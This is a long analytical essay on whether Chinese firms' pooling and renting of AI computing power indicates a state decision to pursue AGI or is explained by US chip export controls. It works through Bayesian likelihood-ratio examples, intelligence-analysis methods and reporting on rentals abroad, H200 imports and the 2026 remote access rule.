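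Schaefer also thinks a leaner system will be good for China whatever happens to the controls, which is close to what a supporter of the industrial-policy explanation would say. The disagreement is about what Beijing would have built without the controls. It would probably still have put data centres in Inner Mongolia and tried to link them, and it would still be annoyed with local officials who built centres nobody used. But it would have had much less reason to make five brands of Chinese chip work together. It is unclear how much of the 2 trillion yuan each explanation accounts for.

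MERICS also quotes Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist on a national advisory body, who favoured more concentrated pooling. In 2024 he complained that too many rival models were dispersing China's computing power and delaying "sovereign-level" ones. He wanted the state to assemble teams as it had for the Mao-era nuclear and satellite programmes. So the idea of a centralised effort was circulating in Beijing, but at least one well-placed expert thought it wasn't happening.

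### Liu Yunjie's "high-speed rail for computing power"

Liu Yunjie has been franker about chip restrictions than the planners have. He is chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories, a state-backed network research centre in Nanjing. On 16 October 2026 he published an article in *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, proposing a "high-speed rail for computing power", a fast and reliable network that would let computing centres across the country work as one. The newsletter Ginger River Review translated the article.

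Several of his reasons are ordinary industrial policy. He wants better connections between eastern and western China, and more use of the west's clean-powered centres. But he also writes that China is behind in advanced chips and faces a "technology blockade imposed from abroad", so it can't copy the Western approach of relying on better chips. Good networks could make up for weaker chips by joining scattered centres into one immense supercomputer. He calls computing power a matter of national security and says AI, manufacturing and defence depend on it.

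*Qiushi* speaks for the party leadership, and its editors were evidently comfortable with the argument that foreign restrictions are a reason to pool computing power, which supports MERICS and Schaefer. But Liu is a network scientist arguing that China's problems call for better networks, and he doesn't set policy.

His most striking claim is that tests in China trained large models across sites 2,000 kilometres apart at 98% of the efficiency of a single site. If this held for the biggest models, distance would hardly matter, and the three labs from the earlier example could pool their chips without moving any. With a 2% loss in efficiency, Lab A would finish in 59 days instead of 174, and Lab C would finish less than four days late.

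That is difficult mainly because of the amount of data the sites must exchange. Distance adds little delay, since light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre. But suppose two sites are training a model with 100 billion adjustable settings, and each must send the other a two-byte update for every setting. Each site then sends 200 gigabytes per exchange. The fastest trunk lines that MIIT wants the country to install carry 800 gigabits a second, according to Global Times' *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure*, so one such line would need two seconds for each exchange. If the chips compute for one second between exchanges and then wait, they are idle two-thirds of the time. To be idle only 2% of the time, they would have to compute for about 100 seconds between exchanges.

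Engineers can get round this by exchanging updates less often, compressing them, using several lines, or sending data while the chips keep working. Liu's 98% is therefore possible, but a result for a modest model on a few hundred chips would be weak evidence about a frontier model on 100,000. Liu also reports that when more than 0.5% of data packets fail to arrive on a traditional network, the efficiency of data transmission halves, and that above 1% almost nothing gets through.

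If long-distance training works at a large scale, it will also make the AGI explanation harder to test. Observers now look for a giant campus because concentrated training seems to need one. With long-distance training, a state could run a large project across ten ordinary sites without building anything unusual.

### American chips that Beijing turned away

Beijing has repeatedly made the chip shortage worse by discouraging purchases that Washington allowed. In July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that it would resume H20 sales to China, the Chinese internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip. In August, the press reported that officials were urging Chinese firms to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Beijing then reportedly banned foreign AI chips from data centres that receive state money.

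Beijing has been nearly as wary of the H200, a far more powerful chip. BIS opened the way for sales in January 2026, but Bloomberg reported in June that shipments had not begun, and took this as a sign of Beijing's growing confidence in Chinese chips. A Chinese security agency had approved nine types of Chinese chips in May. Rhodium dates the first H200 shipments to August. Some of the delay may be due to Washington's licence conditions, but Beijing held up the roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. They would have increased China's total computing power, as estimated by the Institute for Progress, by about 13%.

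A firm fighting to survive would want the H200s that are staying in Hong Kong. Rhodium reports that Tencent's capital spending drifted down in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, and Alibaba and ByteDance were going as far as Malaysia to use them. For these companies, Beijing caused part of the shortage in 2026. The need to survive can still explain how they behave, but US restrictions are no longer the only cause of the shortage. China's chipmakers, including Huawei, Biren and Moore Threads, gain because each H200 that stays in Hong Kong leaves demand for their own chips.

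A state racing to build AGI would presumably want the chips even more. The first H200s were delivered roughly seven months after the United States decided to allow their sale, a delay about as long as China's lag behind the best American models. Leaders who believed that every month counted would have hurried those chips through customs and worried about Huawei's sales later. China's refusal of the H20 is weaker evidence, because that chip is much less powerful and better suited to running models than to training them.

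The refusals could be consistent with a decision to pursue AGI. If China's leaders expect the race to last ten or fifteen years, a strong domestic chip industry could matter more than a few hundred thousand Nvidia chips today, and Chinese chipmakers will improve faster if they have customers. The refusals are therefore strong evidence against a sprint but only weak evidence against a long-term effort. Supporters of the AGI explanation who make this argument have to give up the claim that Beijing is rushing, which is much of what makes their explanation alarming.

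Beijing's refusals to approve Nvidia chips fit the industrial-policy explanation best, since governments often protect young industries from foreign competitors. But US policy also contributed. Nvidia's permission to sell changed every few months in 2025, and a government planning data centres for the next decade can't rely on a supplier in that position. Beijing may also have withheld approvals to gain leverage in trade talks.

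### Why firms go along

Industrial policy affects private companies mostly through prices. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management who has written for DigiChina, points to a proposed 20% price advantage for Chinese products in government purchasing, and to energy subsidies that have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese chips. He writes that Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips because that had become a practical requirement for large public contracts. In his view, the state makes the choices it wants the cheapest ones, rather than telling firms which models to build or which chips to adopt.

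A subsidy gives a firm a reason to use a shared Chinese cluster even if it has enough chips. Suppose a start-up can rent Nvidia chips for 100 yuan an hour, or Chinese chips that do the same work for 120. A subsidy of 30 yuan brings the Chinese option down to 90, and the start-up switches. To an outsider, the start-up looks just like a company that couldn't get Nvidia chips.

Industrial policy is a weaker explanation for pooling outside China. When Alibaba and ByteDance rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, they pay for foreign chips in foreign data centres, and no Chinese province gains. Beijing's industrial policy contributed to this only by accident, by keeping similar chips out of some data centres in China. Regional development also doesn't explain why MIIT wants single clusters of up to 100,000 chips. Officials could want them to train large models for industry or to show that Huawei's equipment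 works at that size, but an AGI project would also need such a cluster first.

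## How far chip scarcity weakens pooling as evidence

A chip shortage, an industrial plan and a decision to build AGI could each lead Chinese firms to pool computing power. Pooling is still evidence of a decision to build AGI if firms are more likely to pool with such a decision than without it. But when chips are scarce, firms would often pool anyway, so the evidence is much weaker.

### Evidence that fits every explanation

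Intelligence analysts call evidence "diagnostic" if it helps them choose between explanations. Heuer (1999), writing for fellow CIA analysts, gives the example of a fever in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. A high temperature is a good sign that a patient is ill, but it doesn't help much in identifying the illness because so many illnesses cause fever.

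Heuer also considers whether Iraq would retaliate after the US bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. In his invented list of evidence, Saddam Hussein's public statement about retaliation is worthless, since he might say the same thing whatever he intended. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would be useful, because Iraq would be more likely to make them if it was planning an attack.

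Heuer warns that analysts tend to pick a favourite explanation and then gather evidence that fits it, without noticing that most of this evidence also fits the other explanations. This is an easy mistake to make with China. Someone arguing that China is simply short of chips could cite the same state computing centres, rationed chips and shared clusters that can look like an overwhelming case for an AGI programme. Heuer suggests asking how likely you would be to see each piece of evidence if each explanation were true.

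### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard way to turn those answers into a conclusion:

odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of pooling if China's leaders have made an AGI decision, divided by the probability of pooling if they haven't. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of such a decision unchanged.

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often governments that want AGI pool their country's chips, and the starting figure of 10% isn't an estimate of what Beijing has decided.

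Suppose first that Chinese firms can buy as many chips as they like. If leaders had decided to build AGI, they would probably still want to concentrate chips, so the probability of pooling is 0.80. If they had not, most firms would rather keep their chips to themselves, and the probability is 0.10. Pooling is therefore 8 times as likely with a decision as without one. A prior 10% chance of such a decision means odds of 1 to 9, and pooling raises them to 8 to 9, or a chance of about 47%.

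If chips are scarce, pooling becomes slightly more likely with a decision (0.95) and far more likely without one (0.70). The ratio of these probabilities drops to about 1.36, so observing pooling raises the chance of a decision only from 10% to 13%.

| | Chips plentiful | Chips scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of pooling with a decision | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Probability of pooling without a decision | 0.10 | 0.70 |
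| Likelihood ratio | 8 | 1.36 |
| Chance of a decision before seeing pooling | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a decision after seeing pooling | 47% | 13% |

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 versions of China, 100 have made an AGI decision. If chips are plentiful, 80 of those 100 pool their chips, and so do 90 of the other 900, so 80 of the 170 cases of pooling (about 47%) involve a decision. If chips are scarce, 95 of the 100 pool, but so do 630 of the 900, so only 95 of the 725 cases of pooling (about 13%) involve a decision.

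Computer scientists call this "explaining away". Pearl and Russell (2010), in *Bayesian Networks*, give the example of a wet pavement, which makes it more likely both that it has rained and that a sprinkler is on. If you then see the sprinkler running, rain becomes less likely again, because the sprinkler already explains the water. Rain is still possible, just as an AGI decision is still possible in a country short of chips.

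The result depends heavily on the 0.70 probability that firms would pool because of scarcity alone. The next table varies that probability and keeps the probability of pooling with a decision at 0.95.

| Probability of pooling without a decision | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a decision after seeing pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 1.36 | 13% |
| 0.40 | 2.4 | 21% |
| 0.10 | 9.5 | 51% |

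The right row depends on the form of pooling. Alibaba and ByteDance had strong reasons to rent chips in Malaysia whatever the leadership wanted, so their leases belong near the top. Mergers belong nearer the bottom, because the shortage hasn't yet led any leading labs to combine. A merger could be strong evidence even if it was unlikely with or without a decision, because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. If two leading labs had a 20% chance of merging with a decision and a 2% chance without one, the ratio would be 10.

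Scarcity also makes a lack of pooling slightly more informative. In the example with scarce chips, firms fail to pool 5% of the time with a decision and 30% of the time without one. If they didn't pool, the chance of a decision would fall from 10% to just under 2%. With plentiful chips it would fall to a little over 2%.

### Counting one shortage three times

Supporters of the AGI explanation usually cite more than one sign. These might include start-ups renting from state-run centres, officials rationing SMIC's output, and Huawei building a cluster with iFlytek. If each has a likelihood ratio of 1.36, multiplying the three gives about 2.5, which would raise the chance of a decision from 10% to 22%.

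That calculation is correct only if the three signs are independent, meaning that seeing one doesn't make the others more likely once you know whether there has been a decision. But all three may result from the same shortage, and outsiders don't know exactly how severe it is. If any shortage bad enough to cause the first sign would also cause the other two, those two add nothing and the answer is still 13%. If the signs overlap only partly, the answer is between 13% and 22%.

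The mistake gets worse if the analyst also ignores scarcity. Three signs wrongly treated as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, would raise the probability of a decision from 10% to 98%.

Heuer's own technique doesn't seem to prevent this. He recommends a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, in which the analyst marks how well each item fits each explanation. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, had 227 Canadian graduates judge whether graffiti was the work of a gang member or a street artist. Those who used the technique were no more consistent than those who didn't. They also describe another experiment, in which people who used the technique tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent, and drawing attention to the overlap made this worse.

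Most of those people weren't professional analysts. An earlier study did test professionals, and those told to use the technique were less consistent and slightly less accurate than the rest. Heuer's idea of diagnostic evidence is reasonably sound, but an analyst can't find out which items have the same cause by filling in a table.

### Whether the restrictions could cause an AGI decision

Scarcity may affect whether China's leaders decide to build AGI, though the example has so far assumed that it doesn't. By banning the sale of advanced chips, Washington showed that it considered advanced AI important enough to give up billions of dollars in sales. A leader who had thought of AGI as a company slogan might conclude that China must not come second. In that case, the restrictions would make a decision to build AGI more likely, and it would be a mistake to treat them only as an innocent explanation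 for pooling.

This is a good objection, and the example can account for it. Suppose the restrictions double the chance of a decision from 10% to 20% before anyone looks at pooling. The ratio of 1.36 then raises it to about 25%, nearly twice the earlier result.

However, the restrictions account for ten of the fifteen percentage points of that increase, and pooling adds only the other five. An analyst who accepts the objection should therefore worry more about an AGI decision, but should have worried almost as much before seeing any firm share a cluster. The restrictions alone would have to raise the chance of a decision to about 40% for pooling to bring it to 47%, the figure in the example with plentiful chips.

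The restrictions could also make Chinese leaders less likely to decide to race to AGI. If they can't get enough chips, they may expect to lose and decide that robots and factory software are a better use of the chips they have. If that halved the starting chance of a decision to race from 10% to 5%, evidence of pooling would raise it only to about 7%. Chinese policy documents mostly favour practical applications, though leaders might have preferred those anyway.

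### Rival causes, common causes and chains

The objection works because US restrictions and an AGI decision could be connected in several ways. In *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, Pearl (2014) draws causes as arrows and distinguishes three basic patterns. The table applies these patterns to pooling.

| Pattern | How it would apply here | Effect of learning about the restrictions |
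|---|---|---|
| Rival causes | Scarcity leads to pooling, and so does an AGI decision | A decision becomes less likely once you have seen pooling |
| Common cause | US-China rivalry leads to both the restrictions and an AGI decision | A decision becomes more likely |
| Chain | The restrictions lead to an AGI decision, which leads to pooling | A decision becomes more likely |

A common cause and a chain have the same effect on an observer's beliefs, but they matter differently for policy. Lifting the restrictions early enough might have prevented the decision if they provoked it, but would leave Beijing's reasons intact if rivalry caused both the restrictions and the decision. Pearl and Russell make a similar distinction with the sprinkler. If you see it running, you can infer that the season is probably dry, but not if you turned it on yourself.

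All three patterns may be present at once. US-China rivalry may have made both governments more determined, the restrictions may have alarmed Beijing further, and the shortage may have pushed firms to pool before Beijing acted. If so, the effects point in opposite directions, and no general rule determines which is larger.

Confirming one cause can also increase belief in another, as Wellman and Henrion (1993) point out in *Explaining 'explaining away'*. This could happen if pooling requires both a shortage and a decision from the top, as it does in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. Suppose a government with plentiful chips would simply buy more, so that the probability of pooling was 0.15 with a decision and 0.10 without. Pooling would then be weak evidence of a decision, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Suppose also that firms short of chips still refused to share unless ordered to, so that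 the probabilities under scarcity were 0.95 and 0.10. The ratio would then be 9.5, so learning about the shortage would make a decision more likely.

Whether scarcity weakens the evidence therefore depends on whether firms pool without being told to. They clearly do when renting computing power, but the scenario's assumption that they won't is more plausible where competing labs would have to give up control of their chips.

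Chip scarcity and a decision by Beijing to build AGI can also both lead firms to pool. In the example with scarce chips, firms pool in 95 of the 100 imaginary Chinas where Beijing has decided to build AGI. Scarcity alone leads to pooling in 70% of cases, so firms in about 70 of those 95 would have pooled even without the decision, assuming that the decision never discourages pooling. Showing that firms pool to survive therefore doesn't show that Beijing has no AGI programme.

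### The security ministry's "counter-blockade" work

China's response to the restrictions goes beyond companies looking for spare chips. *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* (Buckley and Barnes, New York Times, November 2026) describes a secret campaign by the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency. According to current and former officials from several foreign governments, the ministry has spent at least two years helping Chinese companies buy and smuggle advanced chips. It also gathers intelligence on the chip industry. Its minister, Chen Yixin, set up a team for this "counter-blockade" work, and it reports directly to him.

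The report also describes direction from China's top leaders. In January 2026, Xi told the Politburo to take "extraordinary measures" to obtain core technologies. The Central Science and Technology Commission, a secretive party body Xi set up in 2023, coordinates the wider effort. It outranks the ministries, and its head, Ding Xuexiang, sits on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee. In May he visited computing facilities in the planned national network and called computing power a major indicator of national power.

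This is good evidence that the state has mobilised, because governments don't usually assign spies to low priorities. It also supports the idea that US restrictions made computing power more important to China's leaders. Xi created the commission not long after the 2022 chip ban, and "counter-blockade" work is by definition a response to a blockade. The timing is only suggestive, though, since Xi had wanted technological self-reliance for years.

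It is much weaker evidence of an AGI decision. Chen called for progress in AI innovation, industry and applications, and the campaign Buckley and Barnes describe helps companies in general. Buckley and Barnes don't report that anyone took chips from one developer to give them to another. Smuggling increases the country's supply of chips, but an AGI decision would also require leaders to decide who goes without. Infobae's *Años antes del escándalo de Nvidia, China desplegó una red encubierta* (2026) adds that Xi has compared the drive for self-sufficiency in computing to the Long March, the Communists' retreat in the 1930s. The comparison suggests that he sees the drive as a struggle for national survival, which doesn't require trying to build AGI.

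The sources also warrant some caution, because the officials who described the campaign are anonymous and work, or worked, for governments outside China. Beijing calls the related accusations of espionage against Nvidia's chief executive "pure fabrication". Outlets in several countries have republished or summarised the Times report, but they are all repeating one investigation, so counting them as separate sources would also be double counting.

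One part of the story could matter for renting. US officials are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, smuggled chips into China. The company bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and provided computing power to Chinese firms. If Chinese intelligence was behind such a company, some of the renting that looks like private business would have been state policy. But the exact role of Megaspeed's founder in the ministry's campaign is unclear. A related Times investigation found about $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding that had passed through companies linked to her family or business associates. It didn't establish whether the Chinese military had used the computing power, according to DNA India's *Did China's spy agency run a 2-year campaign to smuggle Nvidia chips?*

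If such a campaign had a probability of 0.90 with an AGI decision and 0.60 without one, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and observing the campaign would raise the chance of a decision from 13% to about 18%. Even that increase is probably too large, because the campaign and the pooling may both be responses to the same chip shortage.

The campaign also fits poorly with Beijing's import policy, because the ministry has been helping firms smuggle chips while other officials have held up legal imports of the H200. A single plan could explain both if the smugglers were after better chips than the H200, but different parts of the government may have different goals. CIA's *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999), another chapter of Heuer's book, describes a common tendency to see a central plan behind foreign governments' actions, which often result from bargaining between departments,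 blunders or accidents.

### Two ways to be wrong

A government that sees Chinese firms pooling chips can make a serious mistake either by missing a real AGI programme or by responding to one that doesn't exist.

If the US missed a real programme, it could lose its lead, and with it any time it had hoped to spend on safety or negotiation. Analysts who have learned to explain pooling away could easily miss one. In the chapter on cause and effect, Heuer recalls that India's new government had been elected partly on promises to add nuclear weapons. Most American analysts apparently dismissed the promises as campaign talk and expected sanctions and diplomatic pressure to work, but India went ahead with its nuclear tests. Heuer thinks the analysts may have overestimated American influence because they knew much more about US policy than about Indian politics. Someone who attributes everything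 Chinese firms do to export controls could make the same mistake.

Heuer also describes the opposite tendency, to blame an opponent's behaviour on its character and overlook the pressure it is under. He adds that governments seldom consider that their own actions may have had unintended effects. An American official with this bias would see pooling as a sign of China's ambition and forget that US rules had left Chinese firms short of chips.

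Which mistake deserves more attention depends on how bad each would be as well as how likely it is. If the chance of a real programme is 13%, acting against it makes sense only if missing one would be at least 6.6 times as bad as a false alarm. At 47%, missing one would have to be only slightly worse. Many officials would say that losing a race to AGI is far more than seven times as bad as imposing a few unnecessary restrictions. If they are right, even a 13% chance is enough to justify acting.

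This assumes that acting doesn't change the odds, but new restrictions might. If they can provoke China into deciding to pursue AGI, they increase the danger they are supposed to reduce. A government with other good reasons for its controls, such as slowing China's military, may accept that risk, but it should weigh it against those reasons. Observing Chinese data centres more closely carries much less of this risk.

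Washington can also make the second mistake repeatedly. Suppose it starts with a 10% chance of an AGI decision, sees pooling, and uses the likelihood ratio of 8 that would be right if chips were plentiful. Its estimate rises to 47%, and it tightens the rules. Firms lose more chips and pool more, and Washington applies the ratio of 8 again, as if this were new evidence. Its estimate rises to 88%, though only the supply of chips has changed in Beijing.

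The remote access rule could start such a cycle. If Chinese firms replace their foreign leases with capacity at home, pooling inside China will increase in 2027 whether or not the leadership has decided to build AGI. Officials in Washington who don't account for the rule's effect might treat the increase as a reason to impose another restriction.

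## Whether pooling follows the restrictions

If US restrictions make Chinese firms pool computing power, pooling should grow when Washington tightens the rules and shrink when it relaxes them. Firms on the Entity List should pool more than similar unlisted firms. Governments that can buy any chip should have little reason to set up shared computing.

The first prediction fits the evidence reasonably well, but only for renting computing power abroad. Firms publish too little to test the second properly, and the third is wrong.

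### Earlier changes in the rules

The October 2023 rules, which stopped Nvidia selling China its chips with slower interconnects, seem to have led more Chinese firms to use computing power abroad. The Israeli newspaper Globes (2024) reports that Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner, persuaded investors in Dubai and the US to pay for servers with H100 chips. He sent more than 300 of these servers to Brisbane, where a Beijing company was using them three weeks later. Aw said the number of Chinese customers on his platform had risen considerably since the end of 2023.

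Joseph Tse, a former employee of a Shanghai start-up, said Amazon's cloud service wouldn't rent to his employer, so the firm trained its model on more than 400 servers that another service had arranged in California. He said the firm had to try everything to survive.

Both accounts fit the survival explanation, but one comes from a man who sells the service, and ChatGPT was raising demand for computing power almost everywhere in 2023. The evidence from the next tightening, in April 2025, is a little more convincing because Singapore operators noticed the change at the time. Smugglers also brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July, according to a Financial Times report cited by Epoch AI, so renting is only one of the ways firms respond to a shortage.

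Chinese firms apparently rented more computing power after Washington opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, although looser rules should have led them to rent less. By ChinaTalk's count, data centres with probable Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October.

This is only weak evidence against the survival explanation. Few H200s reached Chinese firms in those months, partly because Beijing held up imports, so the shortage never really eased. Chinese customers have also reserved much of the new capacity in South-East Asia under contracts of five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. A firm that signed one in 2025 would still be receiving computing power in 2026, even if it could by then buy its own chips.

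ByteDance and Alibaba provided better evidence when they applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. ChinaTalk reports that BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The two firms evidently wanted to own that many chips, but US policy kept them renting chips from other companies.

### How much rented computing power is at stake

The remote access rule of 19 November 2026 should be the best test so far, because it directly restricts pooling abroad and could affect a lot of it. Estimates of how much it could affect vary because cloud companies don't publish what they rent to Chinese customers.

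King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, worked out the most computing power that Chinese firms could be renting. She started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies without cloud businesses left about 16 million, and removing the chips that American frontier labs use left 11 million. Further deductions brought the maximum to about 9 million. For a minimum, she added up the rentals that journalists and companies had reported and got 670,000. She thinks the true figure is probably close to the minimum, if those reports are accurate.

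Later estimates are somewhat higher. The Institute for Progress put rented computing power at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, out of China's total of 4.6 million. ChinaTalk's November estimate is about 1.2 million, counting only clusters suitable for training the most advanced models. The rented share of China's total is less certain than the amount. In April ChinaTalk thought remote access made up more than a third of China's compute, but a new model has since lowered that estimate to about a fifth.

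Growth in computing power may matter more than the current stock. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected rented computing power to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and China's total to reach 8.8 million, according to ServerNews. Renting would have supplied 1.8 million of the 4.2 million added, or 43%. If Chinese firms could no longer lease abroad, they would have to replace a large part of the computing power they had expected to get next year.

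Chinese firms may still be able to rent computing power overseas. ChinaTalk estimates that each tenth of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would delay China's frontier computing power by a bit over a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would mean a delay of perhaps five or six months. The effect depends largely on three sites in Johor, which account for about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The company that runs the two largest gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance. If BIS interprets the exemption for recommender systems broadly, much of the capacity at these sites could stay in use.

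### The first weeks of the remote access rule

Firms anticipated the rule. In early November, allegations of Chinese espionage around Nvidia's chief executive made a crackdown look likely. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reports that a major Chinese cloud provider discussed locking in Nvidia capacity abroad, that other companies contacted data centres about reserving some, and that smaller labs were considering it. Traders in China also began stockpiling smuggled chips. Comparing rentals in early November with those in December would therefore partly measure this rush.

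Moonshot AI's response is the best documented. It had agreed to rent a cluster of Nvidia's B300 chips in Indonesia for $150 million and to pay about half upfront, when 15% is more usual. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) reports that Moonshot abandoned the deal after the rule came out. By 6 November, Moonshot was already seeking Nvidia chips from European neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips), according to Hess (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that it mainly wanted to serve users but also asked about training clusters.

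Moonshot has since stepped up the European search and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. The rule also applies in Europe, so a large cluster there would need a licence. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, the usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more, according to an unnamed person who knows its operations, cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The person said capacity available in China couldn't make up the difference.

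In that last claim, "available" presumably refers to capacity that somebody in China is willing to rent out. A government that had decided to pursue AGI could take chips from other users and give them to Moonshot, but there is no sign that Moonshot expects this.

Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, is a less useful case. It missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion adjustable settings. A source blamed the delay partly on American efforts to block distillation, in which developers train a model on a more capable model's answers. The rule had barely taken effect, so it can't explain much of the delay so far, although the source thought it could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model a quarter of the size.

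The biggest companies' statements to investors about the shortage roughly fit the survival explanation. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Alibaba was still assessing the effects but warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad.

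Both firms responded to the shortage by turning to Chinese chips. Their executives expect Chinese labs to rely on these chips more and more, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Alibaba's chief executive has said the company is training its next Qwen models on chips it designed itself. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's chips.

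This could mean less pooling, because a shortage of American chips can lead a firm to rely on its own machines as easily as to share them. If Alibaba stops renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia and uses its own chips in its own data centres, it draws on fewer shared machines. MiniMax was moving in this direction even before the rule. In an August interview with Chinese state television, republished by National Business Daily (2026), one of its engineers said the company was building its own cluster of Chinese chips and expected to finish it that quarter.

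Chinese chips may not arrive fast enough to make this possible for everyone. BIS tightened its rules on foreign chip factories at the same time, and TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to firms including ByteDance and Baidu, ChinaTalk reports. Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to four South-East Asian countries. Any change in pooling over the next few months will therefore be hard to attribute to the rental rule specifically, though almost all of these pressures come from US restrictions or companies' reactions to them.

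### No visible sharing at home

As of early December 2026, no public report describes Chinese developers starting to share a cluster because of the rule, or the state offering capacity to firms that have lost their leases.

The closest thing to pooling after the restrictions is cooperation on software. Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers made their products work with a new SenseTime model on the day it came out. But no firm gave another any chips. The model also came out on 17 November, one day after BIS issued the rule, so the work must have begun before the rule.

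On 18 November officials opened a computing node in Hubei province that will connect computing power in eastern and western China with local customers (United Daily News, 2026). Hubei had won approval for the node in August, before the rule, so it was not a response to it. According to the same report, the national platform that the node belongs to had brought together 362 exaflops by the end of September, when China's AI computing power stood at 2,592 exaflops. At the end of 2025, a national trial platform could assign work to 110 exaflops. If the figures measure the same thing, state-organised pooling more than tripled in nine months, a period when Washington had relaxed its rules on buying chips and had not yet restricted renting them.

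China's cabinet had also met about the national computing network on 11 September, two months before the rule. An engineer at a Chinese chip company gave Securities Times (2026) an ordinary reason for the network, which is that some data centres are overloaded while others stand idle. He didn't blame US restrictions, though he easily could have, since his company sells chips.

Two weeks is too short to conclude much from the lack of sharing within China. Existing providers have until February to get licences, so many firms haven't lost anything yet. Rivals would need months to agree who trains first, and might not announce the deal. The lack of a state offer is slightly more informative. Chinese leaders had known since at least January, when the US House passed a bill on remote access, that foreign leases might end. If they urgently wanted AGI, they could have had replacement capacity ready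 for a lab like Moonshot.

### Listed and unlisted firms

If chip scarcity causes pooling, firms on US export restriction lists should rent and share computing power more than unlisted firms of the same size, because they have fewer legal sources of chips.

Zhipu and Moonshot are the most natural pair to compare. Both are independent Beijing developers that release very large models. Zhipu is on the Entity List. Moonshot was apparently still unlisted in July 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations over distillation, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026).

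If anything, the unlisted firm relies more on foreign rentals. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend processors. This suggests a listing affects where a firm gets its computing power, but it doesn't show that listed firms pool more. Zhipu probably still uses foreign chips too, because a rule on foreign data centres would be unlikely to delay GLM-5.5 if Zhipu trained only on Chinese chips at home.

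Firms that BIS has not listed are preparing for Chinese chips in much the same way as listed firms. SenseTime, which BIS listed in 2019, had its new model running on Chinese hardware from the first day. National Business Daily reports that several Chinese computing platforms had Moonshot's Kimi K3 running on Chinese hardware in less than a day, and that MiniMax worked with nine Chinese suppliers before releasing a model.

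iFlytek did rent American chips after its listing. In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that it was renting access to Nvidia's A100s, according to Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*. By then, however, US rules had stopped every Chinese firm from buying new A100s, so unlisted firms had the same reason to rent.

A larger sample might not help, because many listed firms already had close ties to the Chinese state, and those ties alone may lead firms to pool computing power. The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked organisations that have sought restricted US technology through foreign cloud services.

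An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 70% of firms with state ties pool computing power, compared with 20% of other firms, and being listed makes no difference. Suppose also that eight of ten listed firms have state ties, compared with two of ten unlisted firms.

| | With state ties | Without state ties | Firms expected to pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten listed firms | 8 | 2 | 5.6 + 0.4 = 6 |
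| Ten unlisted firms | 2 | 8 | 1.4 + 1.6 = 3 |

Chinese firms on the US Entity List pool computing power twice as often as unlisted firms, but the difference comes from their ties to the state rather than from the listing.

To remove the effect of permanent differences between firms, such as state ties, economists usually compare how much a firm changes after BIS lists it with how much a similar unlisted firm changes over the same period. Zhipu's accounts provide only the listed firm's half of this comparison. They show almost no change in the share of its research budget spent on outside computing power, but they cover only six months after the listing. BIS has also listed very few developers of large models, so a study of them would have a tiny sample.

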